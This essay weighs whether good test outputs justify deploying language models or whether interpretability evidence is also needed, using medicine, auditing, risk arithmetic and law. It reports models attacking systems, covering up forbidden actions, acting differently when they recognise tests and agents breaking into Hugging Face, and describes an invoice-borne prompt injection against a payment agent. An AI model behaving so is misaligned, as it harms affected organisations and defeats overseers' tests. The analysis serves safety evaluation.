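Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that output tests and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this.

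A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) had warned that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because outputs may become less informative. Anthropic currently considers NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

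## Whether acceptable outputs justify production use

A company that wants to use a language model now can't wait for researchers to explain the whole network. It can test the outputs, and if it runs the model itself or has the developer's help, it can also gather some evidence from the activations. People disagree about whether good test results are enough on their own and, if they aren't, which uses need more evidence.

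### Harm comes through behaviour

A language model affects the world only through the text it writes and the tools it calls, so an activation that never changes either can't hurt anyone. A patient who receives a correct summary of a medical letter is no worse off if the model produced it in a strange way. If the summary is wrong, a perfect explanation of how the model produced it wouldn't help the patient.

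*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, adds practical reasons to rely on outputs. Auditors can easily query a model repeatedly, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the results are concrete evidence about the system tested. The paper argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. It also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

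Acceptable outputs in testing show only that a model behaves acceptably on the tested prompts under the tested conditions. Evaluation awareness can make it behave differently in use. Any output a model produces could cause harm, and a test covers only a sample of them. White-box evidence is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about behaviour, if it helps to predict untested outputs.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that read x-rays using the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of x-ray machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network can score well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data but perform much worse when a hospital buys new equipment. Its test score, though accurate for the old images, is then a poor guide to its performance on the new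 ones.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They prescribed both drugs because experience showed that they helped.

Relying on medical explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those people developed lung cancer and died more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most had a plausible theory behind them. When deciding whether to take a drug,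 people get better evidence from a good trial than from a good theory.

The best argument for relying on outputs is that a trial can measure how well a model performs even if nobody can explain how it works. This argument works well for a fixed model with a narrow task. A hospital can restrict a model to one kind of decision, run a trial that compares it with current practice, and keep measuring afterwards. If the model does better than the doctors, refusing to use it because nobody can explain it would lead to avoidable deaths.

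The comparison with drugs is much weaker for a general language model. Unlike a drug, a model may respond differently when its input resembles a test. People also write prompts to exploit a model's hidden weaknesses, whereas nobody designs an illness to exploit a drug's. Regulators approve a drug for named conditions, while a general assistant accepts almost any request.

A provider can also update a model at any time, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after the trial. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new model version, a different prompt template or new reference documents can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. A company may then have to repeat its assessment or even notify a regulator. It can avoid some of these problems by staying on one version of the model and retesting after every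 other change, but that does not address attacks or models that recognise tests.

Drug trials also include checks on what is happening inside the patient. Blood tests can reveal liver damage before a patient feels ill, and doctors use them without fully understanding how the drug works. A reliable probe could give a similar early warning of problems in a model.

Both sides can draw support from a well-known medical case. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. That was correct for the hospital's records, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Using the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

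Defenders of opaque models rightly conclude that testers should validate the exact decision a model will be used for. The dangerous ranking would have passed a test against the old records. A trial of sending patients home on the model's advice would have exposed the problem, but patients might have died. The researchers instead chose a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.

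### People are opaque too

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that people can't explain their own decisions either. Drivers, for example, often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, where much of the risk lies.

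Employers trust people whose reasoning they cannot inspect, but rarely on the basis of an entrance test alone. They check references and give new staff small responsibilities first. They can also dismiss or sue someone who cheats them, a threat that does not carry over to a model because it has no career to lose.

Human mistakes also vary more from one worker to the next. Suppose each of 100 clerks misunderstands a different rule. A case under any of those rules then has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the clerk who gets it wrong. If a single model does all the work and misunderstands one rule, it gets every case under that rule wrong, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. The average error rate might be the same, but the office that uses the model can suffer a large loss before anybody notices.

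### White-box tools are unreliable

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who say this apply a double standard, because they see the flaws in output tests but overlook equally deep ones in white-box methods. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in a model can't easily tell whether there is none or the tools missed it.

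Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. In BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences, but the pattern vanished in another. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

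These failures are a good reason not to release a model just because a white-box test finds no problems, but a weaker reason to rely on outputs alone, which neither article recommends. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining models neuron by neuron, but they favour representation engineering, a white-box method that reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Nanda wants developers to combine many imperfect checks, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning and situations designed to elicit misbehaviour.

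Combining checks helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose an output test and a probe each miss 20 per cent of bad models. If their misses are independent, only 4 per cent of bad models pass both, but if they miss the same models, 20 per cent still pass and the probe adds nothing. Nobody can assume independence, but a probe and a set of test questions are more likely to miss different models than two sets of test questions are.

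### Decisions that change people's lives

Rudin thinks that no one should use a black-box model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one does the job as well. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of these, the share of forms with at least one error is

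1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73 per cent.

An error in a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, can affect whether a defendant gets bail, and the defendant has no practical way to check the calculation. CORELS, a machine learning program, found three short rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply these rules by hand, and a defendant can dispute them.

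Rudin also objects to adding explanations to a black box afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation may also match the model's answers while using different variables. ProPublica journalists built a simple model of COMPAS that relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

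Cynthia Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as bail or credit decisions. Her proposed rule would ban a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists. It wouldn't rule out language models in general, because nobody has an interpretable program that can summarise a legal file equally well. A weaker version of the rule would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

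The proposal is still useful to companies that work with language models. A lender could use a language model to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents, have a person check the figures, and then apply published rules to them. The model would be opaque, but the applicant could correct the figures it produced, and the decision itself would be open to inspection.

### What auditors can do with more access

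Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list what outside auditors can do with different kinds of access:

| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model |
| Token probabilities as well | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Weights and activations as well | Attacks guided by gradients, interpretability, further training |
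| Information about development | Checks of the training data, methods, code and the developer's own tests |

The most convincing benefit of access to a model's weights is that it allows better attacks. An auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful reply, instead of guessing. This often produces strings that look like nonsense and a person would probably never try. Researchers used an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

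The benefit of interpretability is less certain. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Test conversations can only provide examples. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. In practice, a capable model will probably represent a view that the user has just stated, so the test would rarely produce this result. A classifier can also miss information that the activations encode in another form.

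Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is true of guarantees that cover every input, but testing a random sample of requests lets a tester estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails on similar ones. For many products, that's what the buyer needs to know.

Casper and colleagues' paper and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because the second paper presents black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more. Google took a more extreme position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

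Developers reasonably worry that auditors could leak a model's weights. Auditors could run their methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, where secrecy matters at least as much.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for interpretability on commercial as well as safety grounds. He wrote that companies avoid AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't set limits on its errors. He hoped that within five to ten years researchers would have the equivalent of a brain scan that finds most of a model's problems. Anthropic also hoped to sell interpretability to industries that have to explain their decisions, so it had a financial interest in the argument.

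Companies already use language models without that scan. Zhou reports that the models are increasingly part of software for healthcare, finance and clinical research. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey also moved Anthropic's own interpretability team from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Amodei's argument is therefore better as a reason to fund the research than as a test a company could apply to a model this year.

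### Matching the evidence to the risk

Between these positions is the view that the evidence should grow with the stakes, the model's autonomy and the difficulty of undoing a mistake. Zhou applies a version of it to regulated software by listing six kinds of risk, such as factual errors and leaks of private data, and assigning tests to each. A simple calculation makes the idea more precise. Suppose that

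- N is the number of tasks a day
- r is the share of errors that someone catches before they do harm
- c is the average cost of an error that nobody catches
- L is the average daily loss that the company can accept.

The highest tolerable failure rate is then

p = L / (N · (1 − r) · c).

By the rule of three, the company needs about 3/p independent, failure-free trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below p. Greater autonomy increases the number of trials needed by lowering r, and mistakes that are hard to undo increase it by raising c. The figures below are invented, but a company could replace them with its own.

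| | Summariser | Payment agent | Payment agent with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors caught in time | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $50 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Acceptable daily loss | $50 | $200 | $200 |
| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Trials without a failure | 300 | 300,000 | 3,000 |

### A summariser whose drafts a person checks

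The summariser condenses customer complaints, and an employee compares each draft with the original before anyone acts on it. A team could grade 300 summaries by hand in a week or two.

An acceptable model can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the tolerable rate, would produce 300 summaries without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. Finding no more than ten failures in about 1,700 summaries supports the same bound of 1 per cent, and the same model would pass that test about three times in four.

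The calculation depends just as much on how many errors the employee catches, which companies often forget to test. If tired staff catch only half of the errors, five a day get through instead of one, with the model at the limit of 1 per cent. The company can measure this by planting errors in some drafts. An employee who finds all of 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10 per cent. The planted errors should include omissions, because a reader can spot a strange claim in a summary but has to check the original to see what is missing.

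White-box evidence would add little here. A probe for invented facts might help the employee decide which drafts to read most carefully, but it would need testing too, and it could do harm if it made staff careless about unflagged drafts. For this product, good results on real complaints and a measured catch rate are enough to justify release, as long as the company repeats the tests when the model changes.

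### An agent that can make payments

The payment agent reads suppliers' invoices and sends the money without human approval. The company can tolerate only one wrong payment in 100,000, or one every ten days at 10,000 payments a day. Nobody will grade 300,000 test invoices by hand, but for 30 days the agent could propose payments while staff continue to make them, and a program could compare the two. This would give 300,000 trials on real invoices without risking any money.

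Even then, the trials wouldn't be fully independent. If the invoices came from 2,000 suppliers who each use one template, and the agent always succeeded or always failed on a given template, the company would have only 2,000 independent trials. The bound would be 0.15 per cent, or 15 wrong payments and $30,000 a day.

Fraud is a bigger problem because criminals don't send invoices at random. Suppose someone finds a sentence that makes the agent pay $50,000 to a new account, and uses it 20 times before anybody notices. The loss is a million dollars, as much as the company was prepared to lose in almost 14 years. The 30-day trial would not have revealed this weakness, because no honest supplier had written that sentence.

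White-box evidence could add the most here. Before release, auditors with the weights could use gradients to search for such sentences. After release, staff could use a probe to check for signs that the agent is following instructions hidden in an invoice. If the probe caught 80 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of normal payments, staff would have about 50 false alarms a day to check, which is manageable. But the probe would probably respond the same way to all 20 copies of the same attack, so there would still be a 20 per cent chance of missing every copy and losing the whole million.

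White-box evidence also can't currently replace any of the 300,000 trials. To use it that way, a company would have to show that its agent contains no mechanism for making wrong payments. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

Limits outside the model help much more. Suppose the bank accepts only accounts that an employee has approved, and holds every payment for a day. A wrong payment then usually goes to a known supplier who can return it, so the average cost falls from $2,000 to $20 and the number of trials falls to 3,000. The criminal would also have to get the employee to approve an account first. A commenter on Nanda's article makes a similar point about AI control, a field that plans for models nobody can trust. Its researchers rely mostly on making sure an AI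 can't do certain things, because inability is harder to fake than good behaviour.

The company could reasonably use the agent without any white-box evidence if it applied those limits and completed a month of trial running. Otherwise, even very good test results would not be enough, and no white-box method is reliable enough to compensate.

### What developers base releases on

Developers still decide whether to release a model mainly by how it behaves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside groups have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4, supplementing its own tests. Before GPT-5's release, these groups tested abilities such as working autonomously for long periods, deception, planning laboratory experiments and attacking computer systems.

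Anthropic's system cards now include white-box evidence, mostly as a check on the output tests. For example, the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined whether the model's perfect score depended on recognising that it was being tested. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers enough techniques that Astral Codex Ten loosely based an overview of the field on a guide that follows the card.

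On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", outside organisations that will work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements also support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The table summarises the terms that thezvi quotes and discusses.

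| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
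| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only Goodfire's work centres on model internals, and its main purpose is to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. That may produce safer models, but it doesn't give the public an independent reason to trust a release. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the description of Goodfire's role the vaguest of the four.

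The other three mostly gain information about development, such as training data, monitoring records and the company's own test results. This information could be more useful than activations. Apollo will assess the claim, among others, that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and the training records are the obvious place to check this. In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, the teams that found the hidden objective had the training data as well as the weights.

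Critics say the access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

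Assessors would also need enough time to use any additional access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Some users of language models are also experimenting with white-box methods. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, applied interpretability to financial tasks such as trading, judging the sentiment of text, and detecting bias and invented facts. They believed they were the first to do this in finance, and wrote that such methods were not yet widely adopted. In October 2026, they discussed a method for monitoring AI with interpretability on a podcast, *Ariye Shater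 and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). This shows serious interest inside a large bank, but not that Barclays requires evidence from interpretability before it uses a model.

### What the law requires

Some laws already require explanations or human involvement as well as good results, but not evidence from activations. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such decisions, it requires safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene. Neither the summariser nor the payment agent would normally make a decision of this kind.

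Rudin points out that even where European law gives people a right to an explanation, it isn't clear that the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. This matters for language models because their explanations can be convincing but unfaithful. A company might satisfy the wording of such a rule with an explanation that misleads the person the rule is meant to protect.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires explainability for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

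Mortgage lenders face a stricter rule. Amodei writes that they can't use models they can't see inside, because the law requires them to be able to explain their decisions. A lender that asked a language model for its reasons could get an unfaithful explanation. Under a better standard, from a report by NIST, the US standards agency, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. But Casper and colleagues cite the report as guidance on what a good explanation is, not as a legal duty.

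Other rules concern results. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions, and Casper and colleagues class these audits as tests for discrimination. In medicine, Zhou finds that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization emphasises robustness, transparency, control of bias and continued monitoring. The guidance describes what a company should demonstrate but mostly does not specify how to test a language model.

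None of these rules requires companies to produce probes, circuits or other evidence from activations before they release a model. Amodei, who wants such evidence more than most, argued in 2025 that it was too early to mandate it because nobody yet knew what a law should require. He proposed instead that governments make developers publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
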